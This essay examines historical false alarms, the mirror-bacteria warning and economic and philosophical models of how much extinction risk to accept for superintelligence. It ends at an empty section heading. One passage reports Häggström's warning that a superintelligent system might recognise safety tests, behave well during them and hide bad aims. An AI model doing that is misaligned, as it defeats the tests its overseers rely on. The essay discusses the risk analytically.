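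They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, which gave them 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. A case counted as a real false alarm only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later science had to show with at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk was absent. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and on individual studies only when they found no reviews. Their list of cases divides as follows:

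| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence not settled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms all happened in the United States. In 1971 the government expected a plant disease to ruin much of the maize crop, as it had the year before, and had farmers plant extra, but the disease did much less damage. In 1977 the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a process that appears not to matter in humans. It was also slow to approve the use of radiation to kill germs in food. It withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals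 that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and approved no further uses until the 1980s.

The fourth case began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford set out to vaccinate all 200 million or so Americans, but the epidemic never came. Forty million people had the injection before officials stopped the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

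Ford's decision may still have been reasonable. The flu pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000 Americans. If vaccination had prevented half of the deaths in a similar pandemic, it would have saved 35,000 people. At one case of the nerve disease per 100,000 injections, the higher of the rates that Hansen and Tickner give, vaccinating everyone would have led to about 2,000 cases. About 110 of those people would have died if the death rate had been the same as among the first 107 cases. The programme would therefore have saved lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 0.3%. But one adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, and the committee never discussed this properly. Storing it had a real drawback, because the injections might have come too late, as supporters of immediate vaccination feared.

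Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the 2007 study labels many uncertain risks as "real" when nobody has demonstrated harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values. A commentary from Cambridge Network adds that the judgement of "high confidence" was the researchers' own. These criticisms have some merit, since the study lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate among the real risks, although American regulators regard it as generally safe.

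A weaker objection is that the researchers chose the cases to suit themselves. Most of the 88 cases came from a few works by critics who thought regulation excessive, so the list should have been full of false alarms. Some of those critics had carelessly counted acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer as false alarms.

We still can't tell from the study how often warnings are right. False alarms would make up 4 of the 64 cases in the first, second and last rows of the table (6%) if all 32 unsettled risks proved real, and 36 of the 64 (56%) if none did. Neither figure applies to warnings in general, because the 88 cases are not a sample of all warnings. The agency's earlier collection of ignored warnings has the opposite bias, since it contains only warnings that deserved attention.

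The definition also leaves out some of the most harmful mistakes. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led some British parents to refuse it, but the researchers class this as an alarm without regulation because no government restricted the vaccine. They also leave nuclear power off their list of false alarms, although excessive caution about it may have killed many people. They say that critics who call nuclear power safe consider only some of its risks. The researchers may be right that false alarms usually do less harm than ignored dangers, but they reach that conclusion partly by excluding the cases that may have done the most harm.

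### Why a heeded warning can look like a false alarm

When people heed a correct warning in time, the disaster doesn't happen, and later observers may conclude that it never would have. Suppose experts give ten warnings, five of them correct. Governments act on eight, including four of the correct ones, and prevent those four disasters, so only one occurs. Someone who counts disasters will conclude that the experts were right 10% of the time instead of 50%. Someone who assumes that every government action prevented a disaster will make the opposite mistake and count eight prevented disasters instead of four.

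To avoid both mistakes, people need evidence that doesn't depend on the disaster happening. For ozone, they have measurements of the chemicals and of the hole, which has been shrinking as the chemicals decline. For swine flu, the best evidence is that the virus didn't reappear anywhere in the world the following winter, even though most countries had no mass vaccination, so American vaccination can't be what stopped it. For recombinant DNA, the experiments on mice provided this kind of evidence.

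A stated mechanism helped distinguish true warnings from false ones, but it wasn't enough. Saccharin did cause cancer in rats. Ehrlich had a mechanism too, since a population that grows faster than its food supply will eventually starve. But his forecast also assumed that farmers and parents would keep behaving much as before, and they didn't. Molina and Rowland assumed much less about people, because the reaction between chlorine and ozone doesn't depend on human behaviour. They assumed only that companies would keep selling a profitable product.

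Ehrlich was also much too certain. He gave a date and said nothing could prevent the famines, which discouraged people from looking for cheap or reversible responses. The ozone warning left room for gradual action, starting with spray cans, for which there were easy substitutes. These cases are few, and people remember them because they were dramatic, so they can suggest what to look for but not establish a rule.

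### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things can come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) argue that scientists should not make one unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe.

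Living things defend themselves partly by recognising the shapes of molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and many of the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If they could also grow outside the laboratory, they might spread widely and be impossible to remove. Whether they would thrive in nature is still uncertain, and researchers can't safely find out by releasing some.

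Some of the people who gave the warning stood to lose by it, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had worked towards mirror cells herself. She told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that making them required no unforeseeable breakthrough, since she could list the remaining steps. Two signatories of the warning estimated in Think Global Health that the technology was 10 to 30 years away.

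JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) reports that the scientists asked for a wide discussion when they published, and planned meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, from France's national research centre, reports that researchers in many countries have taken up the subject. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that by June 2026 some scientists were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. In November the research institute RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* to give governments a common account of the facts. Nobody had yet created a mirror organism.

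There is wide agreement that nobody should create mirror cells, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is harder than it sounds. Individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines, and some of the research that produces them also brings scientists closer to creating mirror cells. Regulators therefore have to decide where to draw the line between useful chemistry and dangerous biology.

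Heeding the warning about mirror bacteria should be much easier than giving up leaded petrol was. No company sells mirror bacteria and nobody depends on them, so a narrow ban on making whole mirror organisms would sacrifice little except some research. A ban on all mirror molecules would sacrifice more and would need better evidence.

If everyone heeds the warning about mirror bacteria, nobody will make one or observe the danger directly, and in fifty years critics may call the warning a panic. Scientists can reduce this problem by testing the doubtful steps in the argument separately, such as how immune systems respond to harmless mirror molecules.

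## How much danger people now alive should accept for speed

Scientists would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, but people could lose much more by giving up superintelligent AI, which might cure the diseases and ageing that will otherwise kill almost everyone now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how large a risk of extinction those people should accept for the cure, and how long they should wait for the risk to fall. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges choices by their effects on people who already exist, rather than an impersonal view, which counts all the value a choice leads to, including the lives of people not yet born.

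### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to develop superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. The operation could kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. If she puts it off, a better surgeon may become available, but she may die first. Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom thinks this comparison is wrong because people can refuse to play Russian roulette and stay safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

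His first calculation compares only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose superintelligent medicine gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. They would then live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, average life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than the 40 years expected without launching if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

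If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

The 97% limit is based only on the average. At a risk of 96%, people would live 56 years on average, but that average combines a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years with a 96% chance that everyone dies at once.

### How long to wait for safer AI

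People could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. In an illustration that uses the formula in Bostrom's appendix, one person in 40 dies each year, launching today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and safety work cuts the remaining risk at a continuous rate of 10% a year.

Launching today gives people an average of 700 years of life. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, which adds about 70 years to life expectancy. Waiting that year is clearly better, because each person's 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch and losing those 700 years amounts to an average loss of 17.5 years.

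The gain shrinks as the risk falls, because 10% of a small risk is less than 10% of a large one. Once the risk is down to 19.4%, another year of waiting removes only about 1.9 points. That is worth 27 years, or 28 with the year of waiting itself. The 1 in 40 chance of dying first now costs 28 years as well, so this is the time to launch. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate afterwards and r the rate of safety progress, the best risk at launch is:

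(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r) = (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.1) ≈ 19.4%

The risk takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. Average life expectancy from today is then 899 years instead of 700, although 21% of people die during the wait. Bostrom measures progress by how much the risk falls over a whole year. A 10% yearly fall is slightly faster than a continuous rate of 10%, and it gives a delay of 9.4 years and a risk of 18.6%. With the same 50% risk at the start, his formula gives these results for other speeds:

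| Yearly cut in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Delays of decades are best only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For example, a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting about 31 years. A long wait gains little if research barely reduces the risk, because people die in the meantime, and it is unnecessary if research reduces the risk quickly. If the initial risk is extremely high and research does nothing to reduce it, people should never launch the technology.

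The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year because people now alive have 40 years left on average. Only about 1 in 130 of the world's population currently dies each year, though the rate among people now alive will rise as they grow older. With a constant death rate of 1 in 130, the best delay in the illustration would be about 20 years and the risk at launch would be 6.5%. The right answer for a population that ages is somewhere between these results and the model's original ones.

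The result also depends on the assumption that success would bring 1,400 years. If it brought only 60, people should again wait about 20 years, until the risk was below 7%.

### What moves the best date

The first complication Bostrom adds is discounting, which gives less weight to years of life the further off they are. This usually favours waiting, because most of the 1,400 years are very distant while the danger of dying at launch is near. A better quality of life after launch favours speed, and if life improves enough, discounting does too, since impatient people want the better life to start soon.

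Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even for an added prize of $10,000. Bostrom uses a moderate estimate of this effect from health economics. If each assumption is added in turn to the illustration above, his formulas give:

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
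|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.5 years | 19% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 11.6 years | 16% |
| Life after launch also twice as good | 6.7 years | 26% |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 8.5 years | 21% |

Even an infinitely good life after launch would not justify launching immediately in this case. At a 3% discount rate, people should wait about three and a half years, until the risk had fallen to 35%. When the benefit is that large, the chance of living to receive it matters most, and a short wait improves that chance.

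The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with a 1 in 10 chance of dying each year should want a launch almost at once. A healthy 20-year-old already has about the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so she would do better to wait decades. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore set an earlier date.

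The opposite follows if about seventy years is a full life and later years add little, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, which he thinks people hold mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness that superintelligence might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

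In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely, with an average of 50%, and the system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its true risk. If researchers ran one test at the start, a pass would lower the average to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than fix a date in advance. Such tests can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they are useless if the people in charge ignore the results.

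The tests would also be much less informative if a dangerous system could recognise them and behave well. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström warns that a superintelligence might hide bad aims, and he sees early signs in present systems of the awareness it would need to do so.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may speed up once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterward, they can study AGI itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months after AGI arrives, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

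Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely. It can even be worth hurrying to build AGI, because safety work is most productive during that pause. In one of Bostrom's examples, AGI would normally arrive in five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from now.

The advice to hurry depends on a guess about when safety work goes fastest. If some safety problems take a fixed number of years however good the systems are, building advanced systems sooner leaves less time to solve them. A late pause also requires the leading developers to be willing to stop just when their systems have become most valuable.

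A medical breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying first than a ten-year wait carries now. But near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, which would be a reason for a shorter pause.

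### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. If governments ignored warnings and no disaster followed, the people who gave the warnings would lose credibility. Badly designed rules could add paperwork without reducing the danger. A campaign could radicalise some of its supporters, or lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

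A pause could also push AI work into secret programmes, less careful countries or the military, and governments that suspected each other of cheating might come into conflict. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. The pause itself might cause a recession, prolong dangers that better AI could reduce, create a police apparatus that outlived its purpose, or become a permanent ban.

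The risks of a pause depend on who pauses. Bostrom is most favourable to a leading developer using its lead over competitors for extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when the others catch up. But he notes that any such lead is now only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more danger of bureaucracy and military control. A worldwide ban with good inspections would leave fewer places for the work to continue, which would also make it the most likely to become permanent.

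The list is useful as a set of faults to avoid, but Bostrom gives no probabilities, and no single pause could have all of these faults. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who want an alternative to pausing.

### Extinction risk in exchange for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones starts from wealth instead of lifespan. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. He admits that he made up the 1%.

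An average American consumes about $40,000 a year. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years' consumption, based on economists' estimates of the value of a life. In his model, using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because the growth is ten times the risk. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer, so at some point they should stop using the AI.

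How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one in three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all in either case.

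In a second model the whole risk comes at once, and success raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%. AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The largest acceptable risks are:

| Value of extra consumption | Growth only | Growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (curvature 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Falls faster (curvature 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
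| Falls faster still (curvature 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Well-being has a ceiling in this case, and on Jones's figures an average American has already reached six-sevenths of it. The ceiling doesn't limit the gains from living longer. At his discount rate, halving the death rate would by itself justify a risk of 25%.

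In the version with infinite consumption, Jones also tries giving the future much more weight. The acceptable risk in the middle row then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but rises from 30% to 91% if they become longer. The rise is partly because a lower death rate leads to a larger population, which his model counts as a gain.

### A much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026, first circulated in 2025) reach a far more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where "p(doom)" is the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They expect explosive growth only if AI takes over the main economic decisions, because human decision-makers would be too slow. They compare 30% growth after such a takeover with 1.75% without it, and discount the future at 3% a year.

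Under their preferred assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses value, which falls between the first two rows of Jones's table, society should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. If every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, the limit is about 45%. If the takeover is certain to be followed by extinction eventually, society should accept it only when the delay is at least 196 years.

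The 0.28% limit depends heavily on how the model values being alive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount needed for life to be better than death. That puts well-being within half a percent of its ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing. Their results also imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, whereas Jones values it at six. With Jones's value and their other assumptions, the limit would be about 16%. Growiec and Prettner also leave out gains in lifespan, though they acknowledge that a lower death rate would favour taking the risk.

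Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people should pay for safety if nobody can stop AI. Even if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 30% a year, they would return to their original consumption in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion is much better supported than the 0.28% figure, because it holds even under the assumptions that make people most willing to accept the risk.

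Bostrom, Jones, and Growiec and Prettner could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to launch it. A 10% risk of extinction would be worth taking if success brought much longer lives, but on most of Jones's assumptions it would not be worth taking if success brought only wealth.

### What the calculation leaves out

Häggström is dismayed that Bostrom considers only people now alive, since Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade others to care about the distant future. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In a person-affecting calculation, the only loss from extinction is the deaths of about eight billion people.

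Bostrom has answered that he does not regard this view as correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a reasonable ethics, so its implications are worth working out separately. He points out that his earlier papers were just as one-sided in the other direction, and that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. He planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but put it off and has said he may never do it.

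It is reasonable to study one moral view at a time, but here a small change in the view makes a large difference. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine and a half in the illustration with a 50% initial risk. Their life expectancy would fall from 899 years to about 807, and the risk of extinction would fall from 19% to under 7%.

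Häggström also objects that the calculation counts people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He suspects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Overruling them for their own good would be paternalism. Other critics add that people want their children to live and the world not to end, and that many don't want to live for centuries.

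Bostrom discusses love of family but thinks its effects roughly cancel out. Old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents'. He has said that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in the impersonal analysis. This answer is weak because many people now alive have that wish, and a calculation of what is good for them could include it.

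Some critics think ordinary medicine might extend life without superintelligence, or that cryonics could save people who die before it arrives. Bostrom agrees that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, though he notes that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. His argument also leaves out the possibility that AI could do worse than kill people. If AI helped a few rulers enslave everyone else, long lives would make the outcome worse.

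### Whether anyone may gamble with everyone's life

Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation, but Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains nothing about whether people consent to superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, but thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

One reader of the paper illustrated a moral problem with the simplest calculation, which treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, but if future people matter at all, the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild. Jones acknowledges that his own model also treats the two as equivalent, and notes that many people would accept a lower risk of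 extinction than of death for each individual.

Bostrom replied that he meant the 97% only as the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, not as an acceptable risk. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that a lottery with a few survivors produces very unequal outcomes. The distinction between killing and allowing better defends a government that declines to ban AI than a company that launches a system it believes has a large chance of killing everyone.

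Bostrom also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the date and trying to change it could have other effects. Häggström regards such statements as a way to promote a reckless conclusion and disown it when challenged. The disclaimer is clear, and the paper lists many things it omits. But "swift to harbor" is still advice, and a developer who wants to hurry could easily quote it without the disclaimer.

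A worldwide vote would partly answer the objection about consent, but it would not remove the conflict between people of different ages. If the majority voted to wait 20 years, most 85-year-olds would die before the launch. If it voted to launch at once, a 20-year-old who had voted against it could lose 60 years of life.

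## Speed and safety when future generations count

People not yet born would get no vote on when to launch superintelligence, although they could eventually far outnumber those alive now. On the impersonal view, their lives matter as much as anyone's. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that safety matters far more than speed. He accepted that counting future lives makes haste more urgent, because a civilisation that spreads to the stars late has less time for people to live in.

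### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom imagined people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10^13 stars. He estimated that advanced technology could get 10^42 computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind would take about 10^17 a second. The supercluster could therefore run 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer per second of delay. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also gave a lower figure of more than ten trillion lives a second, which assumes ten billion ordinary humans around each star.

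Extinction would prevent all of these lives, whereas a delay would prevent only the earliest. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total, which would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million years because galaxies last for billions of years. Similarly, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. The number of lives per second makes no difference, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction.

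This is an argument for safety rather than for slowness. If people spend the ten years doing nothing to reduce the danger, they lose ten years of future lives and gain nothing. If going faster made extinction less likely, the same arithmetic would favour speed.

### Speeding up everything

Faster progress today would make little difference to how well off people are in the distant future, though optimists might expect it to help them as past progress helped us. Growth can't continue for very long on that timescale. An economy growing by 2% a year would be about 10^86 times larger after 10,000 years. The galaxy contains roughly 10^68 atoms, so each atom would have to support a billion billion times today's whole economy. Progress must therefore slow long before the stars burn out, and people who live after that will be about equally well off whether it slowed in the year 5000 or 5100. If the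 world of 1800 had had the technology of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but later events might simply have happened a hundred years earlier.

Faster progress could still help if a danger arrives on a fixed date, such as an asteroid that people can deflect only if their technology is advanced enough by then. The risk from natural dangers is small, however. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated from the survival of humans and other mammals that nature has less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. By Bostrom's arithmetic, avoiding even that small a risk would matter more than a year's delay, but the dangers that people create are probably much larger, and faster progress brings those forward too.

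In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the value of speeding up progress depends on what ends humanity. Suppose that humanity has 100 years left, and that the quality of life is 100 units this year and rises by 1 unit a year, reaching 199 in the last year. A burst of progress then moves everything one year ahead. If the end has a fixed date, people skip the year worth 100 units and gain one worth 200, so they are 100 units better off. If progress itself causes the end, for example by leading to a weapon that kills everybody, the end also comes a year sooner. People then lose the year worth 100 units without gaining another, so they are 100 units worse off.

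He calls himself a natural optimist and doesn't conclude that progress is bad. He argues that historians can show how much progress has improved life without showing whether it will also shorten humanity's future. He also notes that he is comparing faster progress with slower progress, so his argument is no reason to prefer no progress at all.

In Ord's second case, the loss is one year at today's quality of life, which is tiny compared with a billion-year future. Both this loss and the gain in the first case rest on the assumption that speed affects only the timing of events. Speed would matter much more if it affected whether humanity survives.

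### State risk and transition risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster progress can make survival more likely. The argument works best for state risk, which is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, each year with nuclear arsenals brings another chance of war. Transition risk is danger that people face once, in moving from one technological level to the next, however long the move takes. A single experiment that might destroy the world is as dangerous in ten years as it is today if people learn nothing in between.

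Suppose that the world is passing through a dangerous stage with a 1% chance of extinction each year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of surviving it is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. If people get through the same stage in 25 years, it is about 78%. Adding a transition risk can change the result:

| Danger | Survival if the stage takes 50 years | Survival if it takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|
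| 1% a year | 61% | 78% |
| The same, plus one experiment with a 20% risk | 48% | 62% |
| The same, but hurrying raises the experiment's risk to 40% | 48% | 47% |

In the bottom row, haste loses as much safety in the experiment as it saves by shortening the stage.

More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the yearly danger over all of time. If the total is X, the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). In the first row, X is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 for the slow passage and 0.25 for the fast one. When the danger depends only on the level of technology and X is finite, faster progress reduces X. If the danger never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, X is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. A temporary burst of progress can't change that. A permanent increase in speed might, but only if it makes the danger fall fast enough for X to be finite. Faster progress may still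 raise the yearly danger for a while, so people could easily mistake a safer path for a more dangerous one.

Stopping technological progress during the dangerous stage would be the worst choice. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1% a year, the chance of surviving 300 years would be about 5%. *The Risks of Stagnation*, in Works in Progress, also argues that a world that stopped growing would be stuck at a high level of risk until a nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe ended it. Going backwards would not help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the world returned to how it was in 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

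The result also requires that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. This might happen if treaties and institutions take a set number of years to develop. In their example, the chance of survival can be about 14% with slow technological growth, but it is zero with fast enough growth. They also accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the engineering of viruses may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research.

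### How wealth buys safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the danger to rise at first and then fall, as pollution has in some countries, because they see safety as a luxury. As in Jones's model, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer, so societies accept dangerous technology while they are poor and give up consumption for safety once they are rich.

In the main illustration, doubling the level of technology doubles the yearly risk of extinction, but halving the share of possible output that people consume cuts that risk to a quarter. If technology doubles and people spend all the extra output on safety, they consume as much as before and face half the risk. The simulation starts in 1949 and sets today's risk at 0.1% a year. The risk keeps rising until about 2049, when people first find it worthwhile to give up consumption for safety, and then it falls.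 From today on, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden leap of ten years in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of risk.

The danger falls very slowly after its peak. The formulas behind the simulation imply an eventual decline of only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Even this requires enormous sacrifices. A century after the sacrifices begin, people would be giving up more than two-thirds of what they could consume. (They would still be richer than before, because output would have grown so much.)

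This result depends on two assumptions. First, each doubling of consumption has to add less well-being than the one before. If every doubling adds the same amount, people never buy enough safety, and extinction is eventually certain. Second, safety spending has to be effective enough to reduce the danger when people spend all their additional wealth on it. If it isn't, only an endless fall in consumption could prevent extinction.

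The model supports accelerationists less than they might hope, because much of the benefit of growth comes from getting people to regulate dangerous technology strictly sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if Andreessen's manifesto opposes such regulation, their paper does not support that position.

### When faster progress adds to the danger

Transition risk makes the effect of speed harder to predict. Suppose researchers do twice as many dangerous experiments a year and so finish them in half the time. If the yearly danger doubles, the total danger stays the same, as in Jones's model of the trade-off between growth and extinction. But if the yearly danger quadruples, perhaps because overworked inspectors miss more mistakes, the total danger doubles.

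People may respond to the extra danger by spending more on safety, and some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses, for instance, can catch an escape from any laboratory in the city. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that with such measures, faster progress can reduce even transition risk. They admit that their model exaggerates this effect, because other measures, such as protective equipment, must be bought separately for each laboratory.

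In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises extinction risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revision, tells executives that risk "is outrun" rather than eliminated by waiting. This claim is much too simple because, according to a passage 2PM itself quotes from the revision, faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. There may therefore be a limit to how fast people should go.

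A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the further problem that stagnation might be better than progress if danger is low today and would rise sharply before it fell. Suppose that the danger is 0.01% a year now, and that further progress would raise it to 1% a year for 50 years and then remove it. Progress gives a 61% chance of survival. Stagnation is safer over the next 5,000 years, but more dangerous over any longer period. Someone who cares about the next billion years should therefore want to go through the dangerous period eventually.

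This doesn't mean people should cross it now. Waiting a century would add only about a 1% chance of extinction, and using that time to lower the danger at the peak even slightly, from 1% a year to 0.95%, would make the wait worthwhile.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

A simple model can show how long such a wait should last. Suppose that a technology such as superintelligence would end all other threats to human survival if it worked, but might itself cause extinction. Each year of safety work makes it less dangerous, while each year without it leaves humanity exposed to other threats. People who want humanity to survive should wait as long as another year of work removes more danger than another year of exposure adds. If b is the yearly risk from other threats and s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of launching, the best risk at launch is:

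b ÷ (b + s) = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

Here other threats carry a 0.1% risk each year and safety work cuts the launch risk at a rate of 10% a year. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, people should wait about 39 years, and humanity's overall chance of survival would be about 95%. With the same starting risk and rate of safety work, the best choice in the calculation from Bostrom's 2026 paper was to launch after nine and a half years at a risk of 19%, which would give humanity only about an 80% chance of survival. The wait is longer here because each year of delay carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity ends, whereas in Bostrom's calculation one person in 40 died each year. At that death rate, about 62% of people now alive would die during the 39-year wait.

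The rule is harder to follow when several governments can launch. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed, perhaps in a war, would accept a launch risk of about 9% by the same formula. Partial progress in safety could then backfire. If a new method cut the risk from 15% to 9%, that government would launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was about 1%.

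### Science and engineered pandemics

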